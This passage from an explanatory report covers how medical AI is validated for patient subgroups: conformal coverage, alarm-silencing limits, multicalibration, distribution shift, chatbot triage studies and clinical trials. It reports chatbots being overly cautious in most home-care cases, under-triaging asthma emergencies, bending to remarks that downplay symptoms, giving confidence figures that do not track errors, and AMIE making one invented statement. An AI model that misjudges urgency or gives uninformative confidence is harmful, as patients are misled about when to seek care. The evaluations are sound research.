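| Two copies of the APOE4 risk gene | 90% | 87% | 56% | 91% |
| | 95% | 96% | 58% | 93% |
| Low score on a test of memory and thinking (MMSE below 24) | 90% | 89% | 71% | 89% |
| | 95% | 96% | 67% | 96% |
| More severe dementia (CDR-SB above 4) | 90% | 83% | 78% | 90% |
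| | 95% | 88% | 73% | 95% |

Separate cutoffs fail for rare groups because they have too few calibration cases. The researchers used the largest available score as the cutoff for these groups, and coverage fell as the n/(n + 1) rule predicts. For people with two copies of APOE4, the method meant to protect small groups reduced coverage from 96% to 58%. The problem is worse at the 95% target, which requires more cases.

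A single cutoff for all patients produces ranges that are too narrow for a group with heavy tails, where large forecasting errors are more frequent than in the whole population. Collecting more patients does not help, because the cutoff would still reflect the errors of the whole population. Among groups with enough cases, coverage under the single cutoff fell as the group's tail grew heavier, with a correlation of −0.83.

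Under the common cutoff, coverage for groups at high clinical or genetic risk averaged 6.1 percentage points below target (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 8.9). Coverage for demographic groups was on target on average, but it was about 5 points too low for people aged 80 and over and up to 9 points too low for people with 12 years of education or less.

To repair this, the researchers first give each group its own cutoff, which deals with heavy tails. Because this leaves few calibration visits in each group, they then pool calibration scores from ten rounds of training, scoring each person with a model that was not trained on that person's data. Pooling raised the typical number of calibration visits per group from about 17 to 78. Finally, they keep every group's cutoff at or above the common one.

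With the repair, 91% of high-risk groups reached their target, and the typical range was 1.2 times as wide as a shared range calculated from the pooled scores. Ranges widened mainly for the groups that needed it. For people with more severe dementia, the range was 2.1 times as wide at the 90% target, which reflects the uncertainty in their predictions but may be too wide to guide treatment.

The evidence for individual groups is limited. The 95% coverage for more severe dementia comes from 38 of 40 visits, so the true figure could be between about 83% and 99%. Pooling also weakens the formal guarantee to slightly less than 80% overall coverage for a 90% target. The repair could not help the rarest patients. Coverage stayed near 91% at the 95% target for APOE4 carriers with more severe dementia, who had about 12 calibration visits.

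### A safety limit on silenced alarms

Developers can also limit the rate of a particular harmful error. Syed and Yasaei (September 2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, did this for intensive-care alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast heart rhythm. Of the 5,037 alarms in their collection, 71% were false. Their system keeps an alarm, silences it or refers it for review. They wanted 95% confidence that no more than 5% of silenced alarms would be genuine.

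Learn-then-Test selects a setting for an algorithm instead of building conformal sets. The developers list possible settings in advance, such as 59 thresholds for silencing an alarm. For each setting, they count the genuine alarms it would have silenced in a calibration sample and calculate an upper confidence limit on the proportion silenced. They reject any setting whose limit is above 5% and, from the rest, choose the one that silences the most false alarms.

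Testing more settings requires a stricter test for each one, as with testing many patient groups. A setting tested alone could pass with 59 silenced alarms if none were genuine. In a list of 59 settings, each would need 138 such alarms, and in a list of 885, each would need 191. When Syed and Yasaei selected a setting on one part of the data and checked it on another, a list of 885 settings produced a passing one in only one of 15 runs, while a list of 30 did so in seven.

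With the list of 59 thresholds and the full calibration sample, the 5% limit held overall. But about 6% of alarms came without a usable pulse signal, such as a blood-pressure trace or a fingertip sensor reading. Of the silenced alarms in this group, 16 of 213 (7.5%) were genuine, which is above the limit. That is 2.6 times the rate among silenced alarms with all signals present, where 180 of 6,133 (2.9%) were genuine.

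These counts are of alarms, not patients, and the same alarm can be counted up to three times because the researchers repeated the experiment with three random starts. The ratio is therefore uncertain, although the risk was higher without a pulse signal in all three repetitions. One patient can also produce several alarms, which weakens the guarantee's assumption that cases are independent.

The calibration sample was too small to support a separate guarantee for this group. Of its 1,555 alarms, only about 90 would lack a pulse signal, and at the observed rate the system would silence about 20 of them, far fewer than the 59 needed to test even one setting. Syed and Yasaei suggest the simpler protection of never silencing an alarm that lacks a pulse signal. This would only slightly reduce the number of alarms silenced, because such alarms are uncommon.

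The guarantee limits the share of silenced alarms that are genuine, which is different from the miss rate, the share of genuine alarms that the system silences. With a 5% limit, the system silenced 4.5% of genuine alarms. With a 10% limit, it silenced 17% of them, although the guarantee still held.

### Multicalibration and overlapping groups

An elderly woman with diabetes belongs to at least three groups, and each may need a different cutoff. Barber and colleagues give her the widest range that any of her groups requires. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (Lee and Ren, 2025) describes a less cautious method by Gibbs and colleagues, in which each group adds to or subtracts from the cutoff. This method can guarantee coverage in every group on a finite list, even if the groups overlap. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends such guarantees to groups that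 depend on the diagnosis as well as the patient's features.

These methods can produce larger sets. In the Alzheimer's audit, the method by Gibbs and colleagues achieved about the same coverage as the repair. But with one forecasting model at the 95% target, its ranges for groups at clinical risk were 1.68 times the pooled common width, compared with 1.42 times for the repair.

Multicalibration gives a similar guarantee for risk scores. In the earlier example, 1,000 patients all received a 20% risk, but the true rate was 40% for a group of 200. If that group is on the list, a multicalibration algorithm will find the mismatch, raise the group's predicted risk to 40%, and then lower the other patients' to 15%. It keeps searching for mismatches until no listed group has an error above a chosen tolerance at any level of predicted risk.

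*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) uses this measure of error:

error in group g = Σᵥ | average over all patients of (1 if in g and given risk v, otherwise 0) × (v − outcome) |

The outcome is 1 for disease and 0 for no disease, and the multicalibration error is the largest average for any listed group. Because the average runs over all patients, a group's errors count in proportion to its size. If a model understates every risk by 50 percentage points in a group that makes up 1% of patients, the error is only 0.005, which is within a tolerance of 0.01. The original theorem, in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, therefore applies to any collection of large groups.

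Halving the error tolerance requires about four times as many cases for ordinary calibration, but can require eight times as many for multicalibration. Protecting a group that makes up 1% of patients to the same degree as one that makes up 10% requires a tolerance ten times smaller, and therefore up to 1,000 times as many cases. Adding groups requires far less extra data, because the number of cases grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Going from a thousand groups to a million roughly doubles the number of cases needed.

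Hospitals have tried recalibration by group on a large scale. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* describes a study by Barda and colleagues, who recalibrated a heart-disease score and a fracture score, each on more than a million patients. They formed the groups by combining age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history, and included only groups of at least 5,000 people. They tested the results on other patients from the same population, so the study does not show whether the improvement would carry over to other populations.

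*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) shows that measuring an existing model's multicalibration error can take more computation than training a new model that meets the standard. An auditor with a long list of groups may therefore be unable to confirm a developer's claim that a model meets it.

### What happens when the patients change

All of these guarantees assume that future patients resemble the calibration patients. A change in how common a disease is can alone break a marginal guarantee. Suppose a program's sets cover 95% of healthy tissue samples and 70% of tumours. If 20% of samples contain a tumour, marginal coverage is 90%. At a cancer centre where half the samples contain a tumour, it falls to 82.5%, although the program performs just as well on each type of tissue.

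Separate guarantees for tumours and healthy tissue would still hold after this change, provided that tumours look the same in both places. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2024) relies on the same condition to guarantee overall coverage when only the proportions of known groups change. But a new scanner or a different form of the disease can change the images within each group, and then the group guarantees fail too.

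Mehrtens and colleagues observed both kinds of failure in tissue images from five clinics. They trained and calibrated their models on images from three of the clinics. Coverage met its target on new images from those three, but not when they changed the proportion of tumours or used images from the other two clinics. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from those two clinics restored coverage.

Coverage can collapse at a new hospital without warning. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, trained five models to detect chronic kidney disease, using the records of 400 patients from a hospital in India. All five had a perfect AUROC on other patients from the same dataset. On 97 patients from a Boston hospital, their coverage was between 21% and 25%, against a target of 90%. Three of the models produced sets with only one diagnosis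 for more than 90% of these patients, so the size of the sets did not reveal the problem. One model did so for every patient, and its coverage of 23.7% exactly matched the share of patients with kidney disease, as it would if the model had diagnosed everyone with the disease.

This was a deliberately harsh test. Seven of the 24 inputs were missing in Boston, so Eniolade filled them in with typical values from the Indian patients. Kidney disease was also less common in Boston, where 23.7% of patients had it, compared with 62.5% of the Indian patients. The result shows that a guarantee that holds at one hospital can be useless at another, but it does not show how a carefully adapted model would perform.

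Some methods adjust for a shift without new diagnoses, but the expected kind of shift must be specified in advance. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes this limitation in the method by Gibbs and colleagues, and reports that the method's sets were much larger than necessary in practice. Recalibrating on local patients is more dependable, but the minimum group sizes then apply at each hospital. For 95% coverage in each of 20 separate groups, a hospital needs at least 380 local cases with confirmed diagnoses, or about 2,000 if it follows Vovk's advice.

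## Chatbots that assess symptoms

Recalibrating on local patients works for a program that takes a fixed kind of input, such as a skin photograph or a set of blood results, but a chatbot takes whatever the user types. The user decides which symptoms to mention, and in what words and language, and may not know which symptoms matter. If ten facts about an illness are relevant, a user can mention any of 1,024 (2^10) combinations of them and phrase each one in countless ways. Developers therefore cannot list the possible inputs and measure a miss rate for each.

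The user also has to understand the reply and act on it. A chatbot can serve people badly if they describe symptoms vaguely or misread its advice, and medical records don't identify this subgroup.

### The same models with and without people

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much a chatbot's reliability depends on its user. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each person one or two of ten written scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name the conditions they suspected and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

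The researchers assigned participants at random to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use anything they would normally use at home, such as an internet search. Each of the four groups supplied 600 responses between August and October 2024.

The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the full scenarios directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group did better, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The models alone chose the right action in 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

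Much of the drop in accuracy happened before the chatbot gave its advice. A relevant condition came up in only about 69% of conversations, compared with 94.9% when the models were given the whole scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16, the user's first message left out information needed for the diagnosis. In seven of those 16, the user gave more information later, sometimes because the chatbot asked.

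The rest of the loss came after the chatbots had made their suggestions. About half or more of the people whose chatbot mentioned a relevant condition listed no relevant condition in their final answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. The conditions that users listed were correct 39% of the time, so users were barely better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

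Common ways of testing chatbots did not reveal the problem. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about conditions for which their users scored below 20%. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient, these simulated patients identified relevant conditions in 61% of conversations, and their scores on individual scenarios were unrelated to those of real people. A developer who tests a chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore miss illnesses that cause trouble for real users.

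The participants were healthy people acting out a script, and someone in pain might describe it better or worse than they did. The scenarios covered mostly common conditions, so the study does not measure performance on rare ones. All three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but think it is unclear whether people using them will do better.

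Ranji concludes in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that patients should not currently use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage. But whether chatbots do harm depends partly on what patients would use instead. For many people that is a search engine, and the control group chose the right action no more often than the chatbot users. According to OpenAI figures in Digital Health Insights, about 70% of health conversations with the company's chatbot take place outside normal clinic hours.

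### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing how well it judges urgency (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*). They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as laboratory results, for a total of 60 vignettes. They logged the underlying model as gpt-5-mini in its "thinking" mode.

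They presented each vignette in 16 variants, which made 960 responses. The variants combined four details that each had two settings:

- the patient was a man or a woman
- the message described the patient as Black or did not mention race
- it did or did not include a remark meant to sway the judgement, such as someone playing down the symptoms
- it did or did not mention an obstacle to getting care, such as a lack of insurance or transport

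The chatbot had to choose one of four letters, each standing for a level of urgency: staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department now. Three doctors had set the correct level using medical guidelines. For half of the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

In the headline result, the chatbot under-triaged 52% of emergencies (33 of 64 responses). Those responses covered only two conditions: an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. After a referee questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added four textbook cases.

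| Emergency | Responses | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 32 | 28 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 32 | 5 |
| Stroke | 32 | 0 |
| Severe allergic reaction | 32 | 0 |
| Bacterial meningitis | 32 | 0 |
| Tear in the aorta | 32 | 0 |

Across all six conditions, the chatbot under-triaged in 33 of its 192 responses, or 17%. Neither percentage estimates how often it misses emergencies in general, because both depend almost entirely on which conditions the researchers included. The 16 variants of each vignette are also nearly repeats of one case, as the same referee points out in the journal's peer review file. The chatbot under-triaged in most responses for one of the six conditions. Even if the six were a random sample of emergencies, which they were not, the Wilson interval for that proportion would run from 3% to 56%.

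The asthma result is still worrying. The patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times, and the version of the case with measurements showed rising carbon dioxide in the blood, a sign of approaching respiratory failure. The chatbot's explanations included warning signs but described the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the chatbot recognises classic presentations but fails when the danger lies in how an illness is developing. One condition is too little evidence to establish that pattern, but cases of this kind are a plausible subgroup to test next.

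Among vignettes with a single correct level of urgency, the chatbot advised care that was too urgent in 25% of responses and not urgent enough in 9%. When the patient could safely stay at home and the message gave no measurements, 95% of responses were too cautious.

The chatbot also gave a confidence percentage with each answer, but these percentages did not help identify errors. Its average confidence was 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong, and the difference disappeared when the researchers compared answers to the same vignette. Having the chatbot abstain when its confidence was low would therefore have offered little protection against errors.

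### Whether the exam format caused the failures

The test prompt told the chatbot to use only the information in the message, answer with a single letter and not ask questions first. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera argue in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (2026) that these instructions caused much of the failure. They presented an asthma emergency to five models, 25 times requiring a single-letter answer and 25 times allowing a free reply. The table shows how often each model recommended emergency care.

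| Model | Forced letter | Free reply |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

For three of the models, the answer format accounted for almost all of the difference. The effect was much smaller over a wider set of 17 scenarios, where accuracy was 63.6% under exam conditions and 70.1% when the models received messages written in a patient's style and could reply freely. All five models recognised ketoacidosis every time under both conditions.

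These results do not show that ChatGPT Health is reliable, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not access it in Australia and tested general-purpose models instead. Language models wrote the 17 scenarios under a researcher's direction, and other language models judged the free-text replies. Each patient-style prompt was a single message, so the study did not test a conversation either.

A smaller test in the same paper had the opposite result. The researchers gave the five models one variant each of Ramaswamy and colleagues' original asthma and ketoacidosis prompts. With the exam instructions in place, the models recommended emergency care in 6 of 10 answers. They did so in at most 5 of 20 when the researchers removed the instructions but kept the patient's question, and in at most 3 of 20 when the question was removed too. These counts include answers on which the two judges disagreed.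 The numbers are small, and both prompts included an obstacle to care and a remark meant to sway the model. But the results show that removing the exam format does not reliably make the advice safer. The paper provides strong evidence that format can change the result, but much weaker evidence that format explains the original failures.

OpenAI made a similar objection to the Mount Sinai study. A spokesperson told Medical Economics that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for a single recommendation from a single prompt. Gizmodo reports that the company also called the product a work in progress, and Healthcare Brew (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the tool "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment."

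Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that their vignettes were complete and clearly written, so real users would probably get worse advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues think it is uncertain whether real users would get better or worse advice, because patients leave out or misdescribe symptoms but can also clarify them. The study by Bean and colleagues gives some support to each side. Some users added missing details during the conversation, but people using a chatbot still did worse overall than the model did when given a complete description.

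OpenAI can update the model behind the product at any time, so the January results may no longer apply. The researchers added the four textbook emergencies on 27 January and may have tested them on a different version from the one used for the original cases. The team plans to test later versions, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

### Changes in wording

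A tester can look for unstable advice by changing a message in a way that should not affect the advice. Bean and colleagues found two participants who had used very similar words to describe the same scenario, a headache caused by a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a bleed around the brain). One participant's chatbot correctly recommended emergency care, while the other's advised lying down in a dark room.

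Newer models can be just as sensitive to the style of a message. In tests by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had to choose a lettered answer for the same asthma attack described in three styles. It recommended emergency care in five of five runs with a structured clinical message, none of five with a patient's everyday language, and five of five with a short message that left out most of the details. All five models recommended emergency care when given the shortest message, perhaps because it contained fewer facts that a model could treat as reassuring. ChatGPT Health's ketoacidosis results fit this explanation, since all five under-triaged responses came from the version with laboratory values. Its asthma results don't, because it failed slightly more often without measurements.

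Remarks from other people can also change the advice. In the ChatGPT Health test, more answers moved to a different level when the vignette included such a remark (13%, compared with 3% without it), but only in vignettes where the doctors accepted two levels. The effect was statistically significant, but only 21 of the 40 answers that moved, with or without a remark, moved towards less urgent care. Three of the 480 answers to these vignettes fell below the range that the doctors accepted. In the clear-cut urgent cases, under-triage was slightly less common with the remark than without it. The test therefore doesn't show that the remarks caused dangerous advice.

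The same kind of remark affected Claude Opus 4.6 more strongly. On the original ketoacidosis prompts, it recommended emergency care in all eight variants without the remark but in only one of the eight with it. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16 variants. A result for one model is therefore poor evidence about another, even on identical prompts.

Irrelevant details can also prevent a safety feature from appearing. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner with a crisis line when a user may be at risk of suicide. In one scenario, a person described suicidal thoughts and a method. The banner appeared in all 16 variants when the message contained only symptoms and history, and in none when it also contained laboratory results and vital signs.

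In the full results, the alerts look more erratic than "inverted relative to clinical risk", which is how one of the researchers describes them in Mount Sinai's announcement. Across seven scenarios, the banner appeared in 17% of responses when the person had active suicidal thoughts and a method, 24% when they had active thoughts without a method, and 6% when their thoughts were passive. It never appeared in four of the scenarios.

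### Changes in the patient's identity and language

Ramaswamy and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of race or sex on under-triage. In the clear-cut urgent cases, the chatbot under-triaged in 17.0% of its responses for Black patients and 14.3% of those for other patients. The odds ratio was 1.96, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.51 to 7.53, so the true odds of under-triage for Black patients could be anywhere from about half to more than seven times those for other patients. The figures for women and men were identical to these. The researchers warn that the result does not demonstrate equal treatment.

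On a larger benchmark, MedGuard, models often changed their answers when the patient's identity changed. The benchmark has 1,000 questions on five aspects of safety, according to UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026). In 100 of them, a model predicts a patient's healthcare costs or risk of death. The researchers changed only the patient's sex, race or ethnicity, and a model passed if its prediction stayed the same. The 16 models, which included proprietary, open-source and medical ones, averaged 0.11 for race, and none scored above 0.5.

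The two studies' findings may be compatible, because a predicted cost or risk of death can change slightly without affecting treatment, while a choice among four levels of urgency changes only when the model's assessment shifts far enough. Some changes in a prediction may be justified, since men and women of the same age can have different risks of death. Others may be random. To separate random variation from an effect of the patient's identity, a tester can ask each version of the question several times and check whether answers differ more between versions than between repeats of the same version.

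The MedGuard researchers also tried telling the models to behave safely. UVA Research News reports that this brought limited and inconsistent improvements.

These studies provide little evidence about people who describe their symptoms in languages other than English, though millions of them may use the same chatbots. Bean and colleagues recruited only English speakers, and Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote their prompts in English. The Mount Sinai team plans to study other languages in future research.

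### Scoring the worst of several answers

A patient usually asks once and gets one answer, which may be worse than the model's average. One way to measure this risk is to ask the same question several times and count the case as passed only if every answer is acceptable. If c of n recorded answers are correct, the chance that k answers drawn from them are all correct is:

worst-of-k score = (number of ways to choose k from c) ÷ (number of ways to choose k from n)

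ChatGPT Health gave the right advice in 11 of 16 responses to variants of the ketoacidosis vignette with laboratory values, an average of 69%. If the variants count as repeats, the worst-of-three score is 29%, because all three responses are correct in 165 of the 560 possible sets of three. If three people with this condition asked the chatbot, there would be a 71% chance that at least one of them got advice that was not urgent enough.

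This score measures inconsistency, but it can make a hidden subgroup look less serious than it is. Suppose two chatbots are each right 90% of the time. Chatbot A makes random errors, at a rate of 10% for every illness. Chatbot B is always right about nine illnesses and always wrong about the tenth. Their worst-of-five scores are:

chatbot A: 0.9^5 = 59%

chatbot B: 90%

B has the better score, but everyone with the tenth illness gets wrong advice, and asking again does not help them. A tester therefore needs the results for each illness as well as the overall score. In Bean and colleagues' simulated conversations, most failures were like B's. They ran each scenario ten times with each of the three models, and in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patient chose the right action either every time or never.

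### The AMIE clinic study

The most encouraging evidence from real patients comes from a primary care clinic in Boston. AMIE, a system from Google, interviews patients by text before they see a doctor. It bases its questions on candidate diagnoses, summarises the patient's account and invites corrections before suggesting possible causes. This design addresses the loss of information that Bean and colleagues found at the start of conversations. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with 100 adults between April and November 2025. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 conversations and then on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash.

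A doctor watched every conversation live and could stop it if the patient seemed at risk, but no doctor had to. In the 98 cases that the researchers analysed, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis 90% of the time, and its first suggestion was right 56% of the time. Doctors who did not know the source of each plan rated AMIE's diagnoses and the safety of its treatment plans about as highly as those of the clinic's own staff, but they found the staff's plans more practical and more cost-effective.

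The 90% figure may be somewhat too high. The clinic's doctors received AMIE's suggestions before the appointment, which may have influenced the final diagnosis. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed that diagnosis, and AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in those cases.

The absence of safety stops in 98 conversations is weak evidence about rare harm. The 95% upper limit on their rate is about 3/98, or 3%, so as many as one conversation in 33 could need a doctor to step in. If the true rate were one in 1,000, there would be a 91% chance of seeing none in 98 conversations. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take 2,995 conversations without a safety stop. The upper limit is higher for smaller groups. It is 45% for Asian patients, who made up about five of the 98.

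Even these limits apply only to patients like those in the study. Clinic staff had already ruled out anyone who needed emergency care, so the study cannot show how often AMIE would miss an emergency. Brodeur and colleagues also excluded patients who were pregnant, had a mental health complaint or did not have English as their primary language. Participants had to use a computer rather than a phone, and they were younger than the clinic's usual urgent-care patients. These rules are reasonable for a first study, but they excluded many of the patients for whom a chatbot is most likely to fail.

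The rules were also hard to enforce in conversation. Two of the 114 people who started turned out to want help with a pregnancy or a mental health problem, although the clinic had recorded a different reason for their visit. A public chatbot would have no staff to notice this.

A conversation can contain errors even when the supervising doctor doesn't need to stop it. On three occasions the doctor clarified or corrected something, such as when AMIE treated a past operation as upcoming. According to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, the version published in The Lancet reports one invented statement and five clarifications. One patient apparently became more anxious after AMIE listed lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, as a possibility.

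Some evidence suggests that symptom checkers can also improve how patients seek care. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues of the care patients intended to seek and the care they actually used. The tool reduced uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of healthcare.

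### Microsoft's simulated cases

Many diagnostic programs have the least training data on rare and difficult diseases, but language models do surprisingly well on them in simulations. Microsoft's MAI-DxO makes a language model play several doctors who discuss a case, ask questions and order tests. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) reports a simulation in which MAI-DxO starts with a short description of the case. A second language model, called the Gatekeeper, holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when MAI-DxO asks for it.

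In results from October 2026, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 complex published cases, compared with 36% for doctors who had reference materials. On 325 hospital records of patients who came through an emergency department, it scored 80% and the doctors 47%, according to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026). The doctors were generalists working alone, whereas hospitals normally refer such complex cases to specialists.

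Most of the accuracy came from the underlying model. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that GPT-5 with a short prompt reached 78.9% on the complex cases. The simulated panel of doctors therefore added only about four points, though it cut the estimated cost of tests by about $3,000 per case. On the emergency records, the panel brought no significant gain. The best results came from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. None of the studies discussed here names a later model, so they do not show how the models of late 2026 would perform.

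The Gatekeeper is a much easier source of information than a patient, who may forget a symptom or misunderstand a question. It has the whole file and can make up an answer when the file does not contain one. Bean and colleagues' simulated patients also did better than real ones, so a high score with the Gatekeeper may not carry over to a conversation with someone who is ill.

The reference diagnoses for the emergency records are also uncertain. Libnanews reports that clinicians reviewed 71 of the records and corrected the diagnosis in 13, or 18%. If the unreviewed records contain errors at the same rate, the system's true accuracy could differ noticeably from 80%. The set includes only patients admitted to hospital with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, and excludes those who went straight to intensive care. Microsoft plans to test the system on consenting patients at Beth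 Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, the hospital that ran the AMIE study, and compare its recommendations with doctors' decisions.

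## Clinical trials and regulatory approval

Microsoft plans to follow its simulated cases with a study of hospital patients. This progression is common because each kind of evidence leaves questions that another kind can answer. Most of the evidence that developers show to regulators and hospitals comes from four kinds of study.

| Kind of study | What happens | What it can show about a small group |
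|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | The system reads stored cases with known diagnoses | The miss rate, if the archive holds enough such patients |
| Reader study | Doctors read stored cases with and without the system | Whether doctors catch the system's errors, in the few cases of each kind they have time to read |
| Prospective accuracy study | New patients get both the system's result and a reference diagnosis | Miss rates and rejected images in ordinary clinics, but only for fairly common groups |
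| Randomised trial | Chance decides whose care includes the system | Whether the group's care improves, if the group is very large |

For the same effort, studies near the top of the table provide more information about errors in small groups, while those near the bottom provide more about the effect on patients. If one subtype makes up 1% of breast cancers and a developer wants 59 examples of it, the number that can show a miss rate under 5%, an archive of 5,900 cancers would contain about enough. A prospective screening study, where roughly seven women in 1,000 have cancer, would need about 840,000 women.

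Archives can contain wrong labels and too few patients whose disease was hard to find. They also cannot show what doctors will do with an algorithm's output. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial in which GPT-4 alone scored 92% on written diagnostic cases, compared with 76% for doctors who could consult it and 74% for doctors who could not. The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) therefore describes reader studies as the usual main evidence for software that helps doctors interpret images. An autonomous system has no doctor to test alongside it, so its own accuracy matters most.

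### The IDx-DR trial

Abràmoff and colleagues tested the first autonomous system in a prospective accuracy study, enrolling 900 people with diabetes at ten US primary care sites between January and July 2017. The manufacturer, IDx, paid for the study, but an outside company locked the software beforehand and kept the results from IDx until the data were final. Professional photographers took a second set of pictures with a better camera, and three expert graders settled each diagnosis by majority vote.

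The researchers set their targets in advance after discussions with the FDA. They expected a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 82.5%. To succeed, the trial had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, with a 2.5% risk of error for each. The results were:

| | Had to exceed | Expected | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
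| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The specificity includes a correction for the deliberate recruitment of people with poorly controlled diabetes, without which it was 89.5%. The reported sensitivity estimate exceeded the 85% target, but part of its confidence interval fell below it, so the trial shows with confidence only that sensitivity was above about 82%.

Of the 892 people who completed the trial, 73 are missing from these figures. The system rejected the images of 33, and the other 40 had no complete reference grading. In the researchers' worst case, where the system was wrong about all 40, sensitivity fell to 80.7%. Also counting the ten ill people who got no result as missed, as in the earlier calculation, would lower it to about 77%. But Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a copy of the FDA's decision summary, says a patient without a result should always be retested immediately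 or referred.

The missing people were not a random selection:

| Group | Completed the trial | Missing from the accuracy figures |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudy lens, or lens the graders could not assess | 120 | 35 (29%) |
| Clear or artificial lens | 772 | 38 (5%) |
| Aged 65 or over | 288 | 35 (12%) |
| Under 65 | 604 | 38 (6%) |
| Black | 265 | 34 (13%) |
| White | 557 | 34 (6%) |

Abràmoff and colleagues report a significant difference by lens status but not by race. Comparing Black participants with everyone else gives a p-value of about 0.001, although choosing that comparison after seeing the table makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The figures also do not show that the system rejected more images from Black participants, because most of the 73 missing participants lacked a reference grading. Still, the accuracy results are least informative for people with cataracts, which are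 common among older patients with diabetes.

The researchers found no significant effect of age, sex, race, ethnicity, blood sugar, lens or site on sensitivity among the participants analysed. Specificity was higher in people over 65. The article does not report sensitivity by racial group. If the disease was equally common in all groups, about 56 of the 198 people with it were Black. With those numbers, and assuming sensitivity of about 90% in everyone else, the trial had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if sensitivity in Black participants was 73% or lower. It would probably have missed a gap of ten percentage points.

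The system flagged 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, including all 16 with the most advanced form. With only 16 cases, the true miss rate for that form could still be 17%. A more sensitive scan of the retina's layers identified 19 people with swelling at the centre of the retina, and the system flagged 16 of them (84%, confidence interval 60% to 97%).

The definition of disease can change the result more than any of these groupings. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a test of IDx-DR on patients in the Dutch Hoorn diabetes programme. Sensitivity was 91% under one grading standard and 68% under another. For sight-threatening disease, it was about 62% to 64%.

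The FDA accepted some missed cases partly because the disease progresses slowly, which gives repeat screenings a chance to catch them. The observed miss rate was about 13%. If each year's errors were independent, only 1.6% of patients with the disease would be missed two years in a row. But the system is very consistent. In a separate study, staff photographed 24 people ten times each, using two cameras, and 23 got the same result every time. An error caused by a lasting feature of someone's eye is therefore likely to recur at the next year's test.

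### The MASAI trial

MASAI is a Swedish randomised trial of AI in breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the trial's final results, excluding 19 of the 105,934 women from the analysis.

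The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one. These include cancers that the radiologists missed and those that grew afterwards. A trial that counted only cancers found at screening would not show whether a system missed others.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
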